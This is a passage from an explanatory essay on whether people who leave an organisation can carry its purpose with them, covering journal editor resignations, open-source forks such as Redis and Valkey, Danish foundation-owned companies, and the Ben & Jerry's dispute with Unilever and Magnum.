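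Neylon, a commentator on publishing, observed that the founders meant the new journal to be "the same journal". In the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee Department of Linguistics' *Statement of Support for Glossa*, faculty members recognized *Glossa* as "the true successor to Lingua" and pledged not to write for, review for or help edit the old title. A mailing-list message announcing *Glossa* asked everyone to do the same and to consider withdrawing papers they had already submitted. Language Log's *More Zombie Lingua shenanigans* called the surviving title "Zombie Lingua" and accused it of lowering its standards. That verdict on quality came from supporters of one side and is worth little without figures. The appeals do show the editors' strategy, though. They could not take the title with them, so they hoped to persuade the linguists who gave it value to stop contributing.

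*Glossa* soon published around a hundred articles a year, and Elsevier kept *Lingua* going. An older comparison suggests that breakaway journals often do well without clearly displacing the originals. Inside Higher Ed reported that Todd Carpenter, who headed a standards body for libraries and publishers, looked at ten cases in which editors had resigned and founded a rival journal. In six cases, papers in the new journal were cited more on average than papers in the old one, and in four they were cited less. Carpenter thought the effect on publishing as a whole was "quite muted".

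Mass resignations have become a regular event since then. Retraction Watch, a news site that follows problems in scientific publishing, lists 57 between 2015 and 2026. Of these, 14 came in 2023, 10 in 2024, 7 in 2025 and 8 so far in 2026. The editors of *Natural Language Semantics* resigned in 2026 after Springer Nature told them to publish about 25 percent more papers a year or have the journal merged into another. Retraction Watch began the list in 2023 and relies on press reports, so it probably misses many earlier cases, and the jump that year may not be real.

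### Why a journal's reputation often stays behind

In *Owning What Can Quit*, Cumming (2026) coded all 57 episodes to find out when departing editors start a successor journal. Cumming is a finance professor with a stake in the subject. He discloses that he has edited several Elsevier journals, started a new journal with another publisher and had a dispute with Elsevier.

His model builds on the theory of asset ownership. Suppose a journal's reputation is worth 100, and the publisher plans to print many more papers, which would earn it 30 and reduce the editors' standing by 10. If the editors could take 60 of the reputation with them, and starting again would cost 50, they would gain 10 by leaving and lose 10 by staying, so they would leave. The publisher would then earn 30 but lose 60, so it drops the plan if it foresees this. If only 20 of the reputation would follow the editors, they would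 lose 30 by leaving and only 10 by staying, so they stay and the publisher goes ahead. Mass resignations should therefore happen only when the plan is worth more to the publisher than the reputation it stands to lose, or when the publisher has misjudged the editors.

If that is right, we would expect owners who back down to do so before anyone resigns. The owner had removed or replaced editors in 19 of the 57 episodes, and it never reversed that decision after the resignations. The three reversals Cumming found all concerned individual papers. A list of resignations leaves out protests that succeeded without them. In 2018, for example, Wiley planned to appoint new editors at the *European Law Journal* without consulting the board, but agreed to an open competition after a protest.

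Departing editors launched or planned a successor in 25 of the 57 episodes. Cumming found that their chances varied with who owned the title.

| Owner of the old title | Episodes | Successor launched or planned | Launched by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher, with a scholarly society attached | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Publisher, with no society | 38 | 17 | 17 |
| Scholarly society | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Independent or unclear | 4 | 1 | 1 |

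A society that has adopted a publisher's journal as its own can leave with the editors and lend its name to the new title. With only seven such cases, two of them still at the planning stage, the advantage may be due to chance. Where the society owns the title, departing editors rarely start a successor. Editors in medicine and the life sciences started one in 3 of 19 cases, compared with 22 of 38 in other fields. Cumming attributes the difference to a shortage of nonprofit publishers willing to take them on.

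The other obstacle is the lists of journal ratings that universities use in hiring and promotion. A rating is attached to a journal's title, so when a whole board resigns, the publisher keeps the rating and the new journal starts with none. A young economist who needs a publication in a highly rated journal has a good reason not to follow the editors, even if she agrees with them. Contracts can also delay editors who want to move. When the European Economic Association broke with Elsevier over the price of the *European Economic Review*, two of the old editors could not join the association's new journal until their noncompete clauses ran out.

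That new journal, the *Journal of the European Economic Association*, also shows that a strong backer can overcome the problem. It first appeared in 2003, and by 2010 a British business schools' guide rated it one grade above the journal the association had left. A society's new journal may also overtake *Games and Economic Behavior*. After Elsevier declined to renew its chief editor's contract in July 2026, the other editors and 58 of the 62 advisory editors resigned, and the Game Theory Society announced that it would cut its ties and look into founding its own journal.

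An owner that keeps the title can also change what the journal is for. In 2014 Elsevier declined to renew the contract of the founding editor of *Finance Research Letters*. Several board members resigned, but they had no society to help them start again. Cumming, one of the three replacement editors, reports that their plan for the journal put a great increase in submissions first and called it a high priority for Elsevier. Over the next four years the journal's output rose to almost four times the level expected from comparable finance journals, while citations per paper did not change significantly. Output had already doubled in the old editor's last year, so the new policy may have begun before he left.

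Elsevier's stated reason, as Cumming heard it, was a ten-year limit on chief editors. He checked 26 editors of its economics, finance and accounting journals who were past that limit between 2010 and 2015. Only 8 left in those years, and he could document a refusal to renew only for the founder of *Finance Research Letters*. That journal earned the least of the Elsevier finance journals he compared, and its board had nowhere to move. Because Elsevier could waive the limit whenever it liked, the limit did not protect the journal from an entrenched editor or the editor from Elsevier.

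## When a software project splits, which side carries it on?

Developers who leave an open-source project can take a complete copy of the code with them, because the license lets anyone copy it, change it and pass it on. Scientists who resign, by contrast, leave their samples behind, and journal editors leave the back issues. In Hart and Moore's terms, the owner of an open-source project has given up the right to exclude others from its main asset.

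Both sides of a split start with the same code, so the split divides only the developers, the name, the users and the infrastructure, such as the website and the servers. If one side thrives and the other fades, the starting code can't be the reason. Splits in churches and laboratories rarely allow such a clean comparison.

Developers call this kind of split a fork. *A Comprehensive Study of Software Forks* (Robles and González-Barahona, 2012) counts a project as a fork if it has a new name, its own branch of the code, its own infrastructure and a developer community separate from the original's. The code-hosting site GitHub also uses "fork" for a personal copy that a developer makes to suggest changes, which involves no split. Open-source developers have traditionally treated splitting a project as a last resort because it divides the community and duplicates work.

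### How forks usually end

Robles and González-Barahona searched the English Wikipedia for "software fork" in August 2011, read about 1,500 pages and found 220 forks. They then checked whether each project was still active. The table covers the 218 forks in their published counts. The last column is recalculated without 44 forks whose developers were rescuing a project that its owners had abandoned or seemed about to abandon.

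| Outcome | All forks | Without rescues |
|---|---|---|
| Both projects continued | 95 (43.6%) | 95 (55%) |
| Only the fork continued | 65 (29.8%) | 21 (12%) |
| Only the original continued | 30 (13.8%) | 30 (17%) |
| Neither continued | 19 (8.7%) | 19 (11%) |
| The two merged again | 7 (3.2%) | 7 (4%) |
| Other | 2 (0.9%) | 2 (1%) |

After a split, the original project stopped twice as often as the fork started by the people who left, but two thirds of the originals that stopped were already dying. Where the owner wanted to go on, most often both survived, though the fork was somewhat more likely to stop than the original. The two sides rarely reunited.

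The sample favors survivors, because a fork that collapsed after a month probably never got a mention on Wikipedia. The researchers also counted a project as discontinued only if it had shown no activity since mid-2010, so the youngest forks had had little time to fail. Zhou, Vasilescu and Kästner, in *How Has Forking Changed in the Last 20 Years?*, avoided the first problem by searching GitHub itself. They identified 15,306 splits, and both sides stayed active for an extended period in only 779 of them, or 5 percent. The Wikipedia figure of 43.6 percent is probably too high, but 5 percent is probably too low for a project with a staff and a budget, since GitHub hosts many small projects that depend on one or two people.

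Zhou and colleagues also interviewed 18 owners of forks and originals. A common complaint was that maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, had ignored or rejected proposals. One interviewee had forked OpenAI's Baselines, a collection of machine-learning code, after the maintainers failed to respond. OpenAI's developers replied two months later, when the fork was attracting interest.

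### What an owner needs to change the license

Since 2018, companies have moved about 18 of the popular open-source projects they own to more restrictive licenses, according to *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (Foster, 2024). Relicensing usually follows pressure from investors. Large cloud companies such as Amazon sell access to the software without paying its owner, and the owner responds with a license that forbids this or makes it impractical. The new license applies only to new versions, so anyone who objects can start a fork from the last open-source version.

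To relicense a project, an owner must control its decisions and have the right to publish everyone's contributions on new terms. Some owners get that right by asking each contributor to sign an agreement. Others get it from a permissive original license, such as the BSD license, which lets people reuse code under almost any terms. A copyleft license, such as the GPL, requires modified versions to stay under the same license, so an owner without a contributor agreement would need the consent of everyone whose code is still in the project, which is close to impossible with thousands of contributors.

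Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory for speed, had a permissive license. The Italian programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo created it in 2009 and joined the company Redis Labs in 2015. When the company put narrower terms on some add-ons in 2018, users feared for the core program. The company promised in a blog post, Redis (2018), that the core's license "is BSD and will always remain BSD". Sanfilippo, who blogs as antirez, made the same promise, explaining that a base on which so many people built had to be as freely available as possible.

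Brockmeier (2024), in *The race to replace Redis*, traces what happened to the promise. When Sanfilippo stepped down in 2020, major decisions about the program passed to a core team of five. Three members worked for the company, one for Alibaba and one for Amazon. In 2021 the company dropped "Labs" from its name and repeated the promise. On March 20, 2024, the company announced that every later version would come under two licenses that restrict selling Redis as a service. By then it had raised more than $350 million from investors.

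The company could do this because the BSD license let anyone put outsiders' code under new terms. But only the company's version could be called Redis, because the company owned the trademark. The 2018 promise appeared in blog posts, not in an agreement with contributors. Sanfilippo, one of the two people most associated with the promise, had no part in the 2024 decision and later wrote on the antirez blog that the switch "was not my decision".

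In its announcement, Redis (2024) argued that it had paid for most of the development while cloud providers took most of the sales. The claim about development is hard to reconcile with Brockmeier's finding that a single developer at Tencent, a Chinese technology company, had made nearly a quarter of the 967 changes to the code since version 7.0.

### Who went and who stayed

Foster compared three relicensed projects and their forks by looking up the employers of the people who regularly changed the code. Elastic's Elasticsearch is a search engine for large collections of data, and HashiCorp's Terraform sets up cloud servers from written instructions. The table gives the number of regular contributors in the year before each license change and afterwards.

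| Project | Employees before | Outsiders before | Employees after | Outsiders after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch (2021) | 67 | 3 | 65 | 2 |
| Terraform (2023) | 21 | 2 | 24 | 2 |
| Redis (2024) | 6 | 12 | 7 | 0 |

"Regular" means at least ten commits (recorded changes) for Elasticsearch and at least five for Terraform and Redis. The later period is a year for Elasticsearch and Terraform and six months for Redis.

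Elastic lost almost no contributors because almost nobody from outside the company had been working on Elasticsearch. Its employees wrote 96 percent of the new lines of code both before and after the change. At Redis, the twelve outsiders had made 54 percent of the commits in the last open year, nearly twice as many as the company's own staff, although the staff had added far more lines. All twelve stopped contributing after the change, though a few made one to three commits soon afterwards, probably to finish work in progress.

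Most of them went to Valkey, a fork announced eight days after the license change by the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects. In its first six months, Valkey had 29 regular contributors at ten companies, and 18 of them had worked on Redis. One of the fork's founders, Madelyn Olson of Amazon, had been on the Redis core team. In a statement quoted by FOSS Force, she described Valkey as a way for contributors to "pick up where we left off".

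The other two forks had less continuity. Amazon created OpenSearch from Elasticsearch in April 2021. Nine people who had contributed to Elasticsearch in the previous year went on to contribute to OpenSearch. Five of them were Amazon employees, one of whom had left Elastic for Amazon before the license changed. Like Elasticsearch, OpenSearch was at first written mostly by one company's staff, with seven Amazon employees writing 80 percent of the new lines in its first year. Amazon employees' share of regular contributors had fallen to 63 percent by the year to September 2024, when Amazon handed the project to the Linux Foundation.

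OpenTofu, the fork of Terraform, started with none of Terraform's contributors. More than 100 companies had signed a manifesto asking HashiCorp to return Terraform to an open-source license. When it refused, a group of them took the last open-source version to the Linux Foundation. In its first year the fork had 31 regular contributors at 11 organizations. Ten of them worked for Spacelift, which sells a service built around such tools, and they wrote 55 percent of the new lines of code.

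So a team of strangers can carry on a program if they have the code and a strong enough reason. OpenTofu's developers could learn how Terraform worked by reading its code. People who leave a company that keeps its code or model weights secret can't do that, just as the owner of the vaccine laboratory couldn't learn much from an unlabeled freezer.

### What lets people carry a project away

Three groups forked Redis, with very different results. Two of the forks, Redict and Valkey, started from the same version, 7.2.4, within days of the license change. Drew DeVault, who runs a code-hosting company, released Redict under a copyleft license so that no future owner could easily narrow its terms. In some ways Redict protected the original freedom better than Valkey, whose permissive license would allow a company to build a closed version. In November 2026 DeVault ended the project and told its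 users to move to Valkey. He said Redict had not been able to build a lasting community, according to Linuxiac's *Redict Redis Fork Shuts Down as Valkey Gains Ground* (2026).

KeyDB, an older fork of Redis, started in 2019 because its developers wanted to use several processor cores at once and could not persuade the Redis maintainers to support this. The company behind Snapchat bought it in 2022. By 2024 KeyDB lacked many newer Redis features, and its lead developer had little time for work that did not affect his employer. Brockmeier reports that the founders of Valkey considered building on KeyDB but decided it had diverged too far from Redis.

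Unlike either rival, Valkey had the people who already did much of the daily maintenance, and employers willing to keep paying them. Amazon, Google, Ericsson and others ran Redis in their own businesses. Once the license changed, they could either pay the company or assign the same engineers to a fork, and the fork was ready in about a week. Three of the developers who cut back or stopped their work on Redis, Olson, Binbin Zhu of Tencent and Viktor Söderqvist of Ericsson, made 622 commits to Valkey in its first 20 months, according to figures in *Community Erosion Post License Change* (Visser, 2025).

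Visser's article comes from Percona, a database company that contributes to Valkey, and its count of departures looks milder than Foster's. Of 24 people who had changed Redis in the four months before the fork, 9 stopped, 2 did less and 13 did more. The counts differ because Visser included anyone with even one commit, as well as Redis's own employees, who increased their work after the outsiders left.

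Most relicensed projects don't have a second team outside the company ready to take over. Lumbard, Mohammad Afzali and Link (2026), in *Before and After the Switch*, studied four of them, MongoDB, Terraform, Kibana and Schema Registry, in the year before and the year after the license change. The owner's employees made most of the commits in both years. Activity was mostly stable or slightly lower, and the researchers found no mass departure of the main outside contributors, though some became less active. They suggest that relicensing may stop a community from growing without breaking it up.

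MongoDB changed its license in 2018, and nobody created a lasting fork. In the fiscal year before Redis made the same change, MongoDB's revenue grew more than 30 percent to $1.68 billion, although it still lost $345 million. Redis's investors may have hoped for similar growth, but license changes may have had little to do with such results. Foster cites the analyst Rachel Stephens's comparison of several companies that changed their licenses, which found no evidence that the change affected their finances.

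The evidence on forks is narrow. Foster studied only three cases and counted only code, leaving out planning, documentation and help for users. Foster also chose the cases from relicensings that had led to a sustained fork, so none of the three failed, which makes Redict a useful addition. Even so, the pattern is consistent. An owner can change a project's license terms and keep the project if it has hired nearly everyone who understands it, unless customers care enough to pay for a new team. If the owner depends on other companies' engineers, it can lose them in a week.

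### Redis and Valkey since the split

In December 2024 Sanfilippo returned to the company that had broken his promise. He wrote that he had contacted the company himself, had a normal salary and held stock options as before. He described himself as an extremist "only about software design" and did not think the quarrel with the community was mainly about licensing. He thought cloud providers had made it hard to earn a living from open source, and that the new terms still let most people use Redis much as they had.

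Five months later the company made Redis open source again. From version 8, released on May 1, 2025, users can choose the AGPL, a copyleft license that requires anyone who offers a modified version over a network to publish the changes. Sanfilippo wrote in another post on the antirez blog that some colleagues had wanted the AGPL all along and that he had helped their case a little. He had written a large new feature partly because he expected it to be open. Heise's *Redis* reports that the chief executive, Rowan Trollope, thought the narrower license had served its purpose because Amazon and Google now maintained their own version.

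The return did not restore the 2018 promise. The AGPL is stricter than the BSD license, and many companies forbid their staff to use software released under it. Since March 2024 the company has also required outside contributors to accept an agreement before it will consider their code. DeVault warned Redict's users that this agreement could allow another change of license. The company can probably still change the license, while everyone else must follow the AGPL.

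Most of the old Redis contributors stayed with Valkey. In *Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability*, Foster (2026) counted 52 regular contributors at 13 companies in Valkey's first full year. She found that 22 of them had worked on Redis, so more than half had not contributed to the original project.

By April 2026 the two projects were developing at a similar pace. RedMonk's *Two Years of Valkey* (2026) found that Valkey had received slightly more commits than Redis in all but two months of the previous year. Valkey also had more active contributors, though usually fewer than ten more, and they came from many more organizations. Redis staff still did most of the work on Redis, and Sanfilippo was one of its main contributors. RedMonk, whose clients include Amazon and Google but not Redis, noted that most forks are in decline by this stage and that Valkey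 showed no sign of decline. Visser had reported a wider gap for 2025, with about 80 proposed changes a month for Valkey and 42 for Redis, but proposals vary a good deal in size.

Users have moved more slowly than developers, and nobody has a reliable count of them. Using GitHub stars as a rough guide, Foster concluded that people use both the originals and the forks, but that the originals have lost some users, especially where a foundation hosted the fork. Some large users have switched. Arch Linux, a version of the Linux operating system, replaced Redis with Valkey in April 2025 (Linuxiac, *Arch Says Goodbye to Redis, Adopts Valkey*, 2025). In November 2026 Cloud.gov, a hosting platform for US government agencies, gave its Redis users until January 15, 2027, to migrate (Linuxiac, *US Government's Cloud.gov Drops Redis in Favor of Valkey*, 2026). Switching is easy because Redis and Valkey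 still work in nearly the same way, so the name ties users down less than a journal's rating ties down authors. Switching may get harder as the two add different features.

Whether the company or Valkey carries on Redis depends on what one takes the project's purpose to have been. The company has the legal authority, the name and the founder. Valkey has the original license and most of the outsiders who maintained the program in its last year under that license. Both have the capacity to continue. If the purpose was a fast and simple database that its inventor would be proud of, the company has a fair claim. If it was a common base that nobody could close off, as Sanfilippo himself described it in 2018, Valkey has kept closer to it.

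No single company owns Valkey, which gives it some protection against another broken promise. *ValkeyConf 2026* (Pham, 2026), an account on the project's own site, describes a talk in which the maintainer Jacob Murphy compared centralized control to a computer system with a single point of failure. Shared control requires more meetings but survives a change of strategy at any one member. However, RedMonk counted 30 Valkey contributors from Amazon and no more than a handful from any other named company. If Amazon withdrew its engineers, the rules would remain, but far fewer people would be left to do the work. The number of contributors nearly doubled in 2026, helped by AI tools that write code, but the project now struggles to find enough experienced people to review their submissions.

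### Freenode: the name without the staff

Freenode was a chat network where thousands of open-source projects held their daily discussions. Volunteers ran it on servers that sponsors lent them. In 2017 the head of the staff, Christel Dahlskjaer, transferred a company called Freenode Limited to Andrew Lee, the founder of a VPN company. Other volunteers understood that Freenode Limited would have no say in running the network, but Lee believed he had acquired the network itself. The disagreement made little practical difference for about four years, because the volunteers kept making the decisions.

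In the spring of 2021 Lee began to assert control. On May 19 most of the staff resigned and opened a rival network, Libera Chat, organized as a nonprofit association in Sweden. Lee kept the old network's name, its internet address and the database in which projects had registered their channels, or chat rooms. The former staff knew how to run a network, and the software they needed was free.

Projects had little reason to stay on Freenode. Moving mainly meant telling members to connect to a different address, and Ubuntu and Wikimedia were among those that did so within weeks. The new managers also drove people away. In late May they took over hundreds of channels, many for merely mentioning Libera Chat in their descriptions. In June they moved the network to new software and discarded the old registrations, one of the few assets the departing staff could not copy, so even loyal users had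 to register again.

Libera Chat overtook Freenode that summer and became the largest network of its type. It still has tens of thousands of people connected at a time, while Freenode never recovered the projects it lost. Lee may have been right about who owned Freenode, but the name he owned was valuable only while people expected to find one another there.

### OpenOffice and LibreOffice

A familiar name can still be valuable after a project's developers leave, as the longer history of OpenOffice.org shows. OpenOffice.org was a free alternative to Microsoft Office, and its owner, Sun Microsystems, made the code open source in 2000. Oracle bought Sun in January 2010, and many contributors doubted that it would support the project. That September, a group of them set up The Document Foundation and published a fork called LibreOffice. Robles and González-Barahona classify LibreOffice among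 forks whose developers wanted a project more responsive to its community.

LibreOffice's founders invited Oracle to join them and donate the OpenOffice.org name. Oracle declined, and asked members of the OpenOffice.org community council who had joined the new foundation to resign from the council. Most makers of Linux systems soon replaced OpenOffice.org with LibreOffice. In 2011 Oracle stopped selling its commercial version and gave the code and trademark to the Apache Software Foundation, a charity that hosts software projects. The name therefore went to an organization with nearly the same aims as the people who had left.

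Apache OpenOffice never rebuilt a comparable team. It published its last substantial new version, 4.1, in 2014, and its later releases have mainly been small repairs. In 2016 the volunteer who chaired the project raised the possibility of closing it, because it had too few developers to fix security flaws quickly. LibreOffice publishes two major versions a year. The licenses also favor LibreOffice, which may take code from Apache OpenOffice, while Apache's rules do not allow the project to take LibreOffice's improvements.

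People kept downloading OpenOffice after the split, and in October 2020 Apache announced that it had passed 300 million downloads. That month The Document Foundation published an open letter asking Apache to tell its users that LibreOffice existed and was more up to date. Software engineers had followed the developers to LibreOffice within months, but people who want a free word processor search for a name they remember, and Apache still offers OpenOffice.

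## Which ownership arrangements have kept a purpose after the founders left?

Redis could drop its 2018 promise because the company itself held the power to withdraw it. Founders who want a commitment to outlast them usually try to give that power to someone else before they leave. Several Danish industrialists gave their companies to foundations. The founders of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's relied on conditions in a contract of sale, and the family behind the clothing company Patagonia gave its voting shares to a trust.

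### Foundations that own companies

In foundation ownership, a foundation controls a business company. The founder gives the foundation a controlling stake, and the foundation's board votes those shares to choose the company's directors. The foundation has a charter but no shareholders, so no heir can sell the company and no investor can press the foundation for dividends. The foundation receives part of the profits the company pays out and can give that money away or reinvest it.

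Foundation control of companies is most common in Denmark. The brewer J. C. Jacobsen created the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876 to support science and later left it his brewery. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters chooses the foundation's board, so neither the family nor the brewery controls it. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds a little over a quarter of the shares in the drug maker Novo Nordisk, but has about three quarters of the votes.

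A Danish foundation's board can change the charter only with the consent of a public authority. The Carlsberg Foundation's charter used to require it to own more than half of the brewery's capital. In 2007 the foundation changed the charter to require only a quarter, as long as it kept more than half of the votes. The brewery could then issue shares to help buy a British rival, and the foundation kept control while giving up part of its claim on the profits.

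*Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) provides the best evidence on how foundation-owned companies behave. It followed 394 Danish companies owned by industrial foundations from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with about 50,000 other companies a year.

| Measure | Foundation-owned | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Equity as a share of assets | 52% | 42% |
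| Left the data and later closed (including some mergers) | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| Score on an index of long-term behavior, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Estimated chance of surviving beyond 40 years | 30% | 10% |

The foundation-owned companies averaged 817 employees, compared with 38 in the other group, so the researchers repeated the comparisons among large companies only. Most of the differences held. The gap in long-term behavior was small throughout.

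Foundation-owned companies lost more managers a year on average than other companies, 0.13 against 0.07, but only because they employed more of them. After adjusting for the number of managers, they lost about 0.07 fewer a year, or one fewer every 14 years. This estimated difference disappeared in the year after a company made a loss, when foundation-owned companies lost more managers than family companies did. Thomsen and colleagues suggest that family owners find it hard to dismiss themselves or their relatives. *The Governance of Industrial Foundations Executive and Director Turnover* (2023), from the same research center, also found lower turnover among both executives and directors.

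The survival figures overstate the advantage of foundation ownership, because founders often set up a foundation some 30 years after starting the company, and companies that failed at 10 or 20 never had the chance to join the group. In a fairer comparison, limited to companies that had reached 30, 80 percent of the ordinary ones had gone by age 60, compared with 30 percent of the foundation-owned ones. Even this gap doesn't prove that foundation ownership helps companies survive, since founders are more likely to set up a foundation for a sound company, and the researchers acknowledge that this may explain part of it. They also found no clear difference in closures between foundation-owned and family companies, which suggests that much of the effect comes from having a committed owner of any kind.

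Nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, helped pay for this research on industrial foundations, according to a 2019 correction by Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (*Corrigendum*). The Novo Nordisk Foundation also endowed Steen Thomsen's chair, according to Copenhagen Business School's *Research Materials*. The findings rest on official registers and company accounts, so the funding gives more reason to be careful with the summaries than with the counts. For instance, in Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever*, Thomsen claims that industrial foundations live five times longer than other companies, but the 2018 article supports a threefold difference in survival at 40 years, before any allowance for late founding.

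None of these measures shows whether a company kept to its founder's purpose. An organization can survive by giving up its purpose, as the Townsend organization, described earlier, did when it replaced politics with recreation. For many industrial foundations the distinction hardly matters, because their purpose is to preserve the company. It does matter for a foundation that exists mainly to cure a disease or support science. Thomsen and colleagues left out foundations whose business concerns were secondary to charity, though those would tell us most about keeping a mission.

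Critics worry that foundations will drift because, like other nonprofits, they have no shareholders to complain when the board grows lazy. PhiLab's *Danish Industrial Foundations* lists bureaucratic inertia and strategic drift among the risks and describes Denmark's response, a code of good governance that requires foundations to comply or explain why they don't. Thomsen's *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (1996) gives some reassurance about laziness. Among the 300 largest Danish companies between 1982 and 1992, those owned by foundations performed slightly better than the rest.

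In 2025, after Novo Nordisk had lost ground to an American competitor in weight-loss drugs, the Novo Nordisk Foundation wanted to renew the company's board faster than the chair did. The chair and six other directors left, and the foundation's own chair, a former chief executive of the company, took over as the company's chair. The foundation could act quickly and without a lawsuit because it had the votes. The dispute was about commercial performance, however, so it is good evidence that a foundation can replace a board, but not that it would do so to protect a purpose that cost the company money.

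### The promise to Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield started Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978, and the company became known for its political campaigns as well as its ice cream. In April 2000 the consumer goods group Unilever agreed to buy it for $326 million, or $43.60 a share (Unilever, 2000). A public company can rarely refuse a generous offer, so the founders tried to secure the social mission through the terms of sale.

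The merger agreement, which Law Insider reproduces, gave the new subsidiary a board of eleven. Seven independent directors, mostly from the old board, would choose their own successors. Meadowbrook Lane, an outside investment firm, would name two more directors, and Unilever would name one. The last seat went to the chief executive, whom Unilever appointed. As the only shareholder, Unilever had to elect the directors' candidates each year. It could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors requested it in writing.

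This board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. It could stop the chief executive from launching a product, changing a recipe, approving marketing or licensing the trademark if a majority reasonably found that the step would damage the brand's essential character. Unilever was responsible for finance, operations and anything else the agreement had not assigned to the board. It had the final say on the annual business plan and, after consulting a committee of the board in good faith, on hiring and firing the chief executive.

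The company also had to keep giving to charity. The annual sum was $1.1 million, adjusted for the rise in producer prices and the growth in the volume of ice cream sold since 1999. If prices rose by half and sales volume doubled, the contribution would be $1.1 million × 1.5 × 2, or $3.3 million. The board could give part of it to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a separate charity, but after ten years Unilever could object if the foundation's activities were no longer "reasonably acceptable" to it.

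Ronald Soiefer, a Unilever lawyer, later said of the arrangement, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." The quotation appears in Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a court brief by the charity, the company and the directors. By the plaintiffs' account, the board prevented the closure of a Vermont factory, resisted cheaper ingredients and banned genetically modified ones. Unilever paid the foundation more than $68 million over 24 years.

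### How the arrangement broke down

In 2021 Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Its owner, Unilever, then sold the brand's rights in Israel to the local licensee, Avi Zinger, who would keep selling in the West Bank. The Ben & Jerry's board voted 5 to 2 to sue Unilever, and both of Unilever's appointees voted against, according to Fortune (2022). The parties settled in December 2022, and Unilever again promised to respect the board's authority.

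Less than two years later, in November 2024, the independent directors sued again, alleging that Unilever had blocked four attempts to call for a ceasefire in Gaza and had threatened to dismantle the board (Fortune (2024)). They later alleged in their brief that Unilever had blocked a post for Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025 because it named him. They also alleged that Unilever had told the chief executive, David Stever, that he would lose his job unless the directors changed their behavior, and had removed him that March. Unilever denies censoring the company and says Stever resigned voluntarily.

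Greenfield resigned in September 2025 after 47 years. He wrote that the independence on which the founders had based the sale was gone and that he could not in good conscience remain an employee. Unilever was about to spin off its ice cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, and the founders had been campaigning under the slogan "Free Ben & Jerry's" for it to release the brand first. Cohen said that investors who shared the brand's values would pay between $1.5 billion and $2.5 billion for it, but the owner refused to sell. Unlike the Redis contributors, the founders can't start again from a copy, because the owner holds the trademark, which includes their first names.

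Magnum became independent on December 6, 2025, and within ten days it had introduced new rules for who could sit on the Ben & Jerry's board, including a nine-year term limit that counted past service and a new code of conduct for directors to sign. The term limit removed three directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. By late January six of the eight board members had gone, and the two who remained had links to Magnum and Unilever (Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026)).

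Magnum's legal argument depends on a distinction between removing a director and finding one ineligible. The merger agreement barred ineligible directors from election and defined ineligibility narrowly. The definition covered, for example, people who had publicly disparaged the parent company or tried to sabotage the original sale, according to ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry’s legal battle* (2026). Magnum says it lawfully amended the subsidiary's bylaws, as a sole shareholder may. The agreement had also required directors to follow Unilever's code of conduct, so owner-set standards for directors weren't new. The directors answer that finding them ineligible amounts to removal, which the owner had promised not to do. They add that most of those who lost their seats had served less than nine years.

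Magnum says an audit found weak financial controls and conflicts of interest at the foundation, which Mittal also helped to run. The plaintiffs say the audit found no wrongdoing and that Unilever ordered it to punish them for suing. In September 2026 Magnum alleged that Mittal had been "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" as chair (Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026)). Mittal is suing both companies for defamation and says they set out to discredit her for supporting Palestinian rights. No court has decided which account is right.

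### Who may sue for Ben & Jerry's

In August 2026 a federal judge, Kevin Castel, dismissed seven of the ten claims, and part of an eighth, in Ben & Jerry's lawsuit against Unilever. Castel found that the "plain meaning" of the merger agreement did not entitle the independent directors or the foundation to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors (Stempel, 2026, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry’s lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*). The directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules, and the claims about missed payments continue.

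The directors had anticipated this difficulty, conceding in their brief that Ben & Jerry's is a party to the merger agreement but the board is not. If only the owner, or a chief executive the owner appoints, can act for Ben & Jerry's, then enforcing the agreement requires the owner to sue itself. The directors argued that such a promise would be worthless, and that a court should therefore read "primary responsibility" to include the right to sue. Their argument explains why anyone would have created the board. But the agreement assigned responsibilities in detail and, on Castel's reading, did not give these directors that right. A judge who added it would be rewriting a contract between well-advised parties.

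The sellers had thought about enforcement in 2000. Food Online (2000) reported that two board members could sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it broke the agreement. The report did not name them, but Meadowbrook Lane filled two seats on the board. If those were the two, the power to sue went to the directors that firm would choose and not to the seven who have been in court.

Within days of the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors and signaled that it would replace the foundation entirely, according to *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026). Cohen objected that the company had added the directors improperly and asked whether the brand would "continue to take stands that not everybody agrees with". A spokesperson replied that the appointments gave the company the governance that the merger agreement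 called for. The new directors have worked on civil rights, environmental justice and free speech (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission*), and Magnum insists that the brand is still a "bold voice for social justice" (The Straits Times, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s co-founder says brand being ‘destroyed’ by Magnum*). The directors may well share the founders' beliefs, but knowing what happened to their predecessors may make them more cautious about acting on those beliefs.

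The contract protected a lot for about twenty years, including years when neither founder ran the company. It began to fail once the board's decisions embarrassed the owner in its other markets. Daily Journal's *When 'mission protection' meets M&A reality* (2026) reports that corporate lawyers now ask whether the structure could ever have lasted.

### Patagonia's trust

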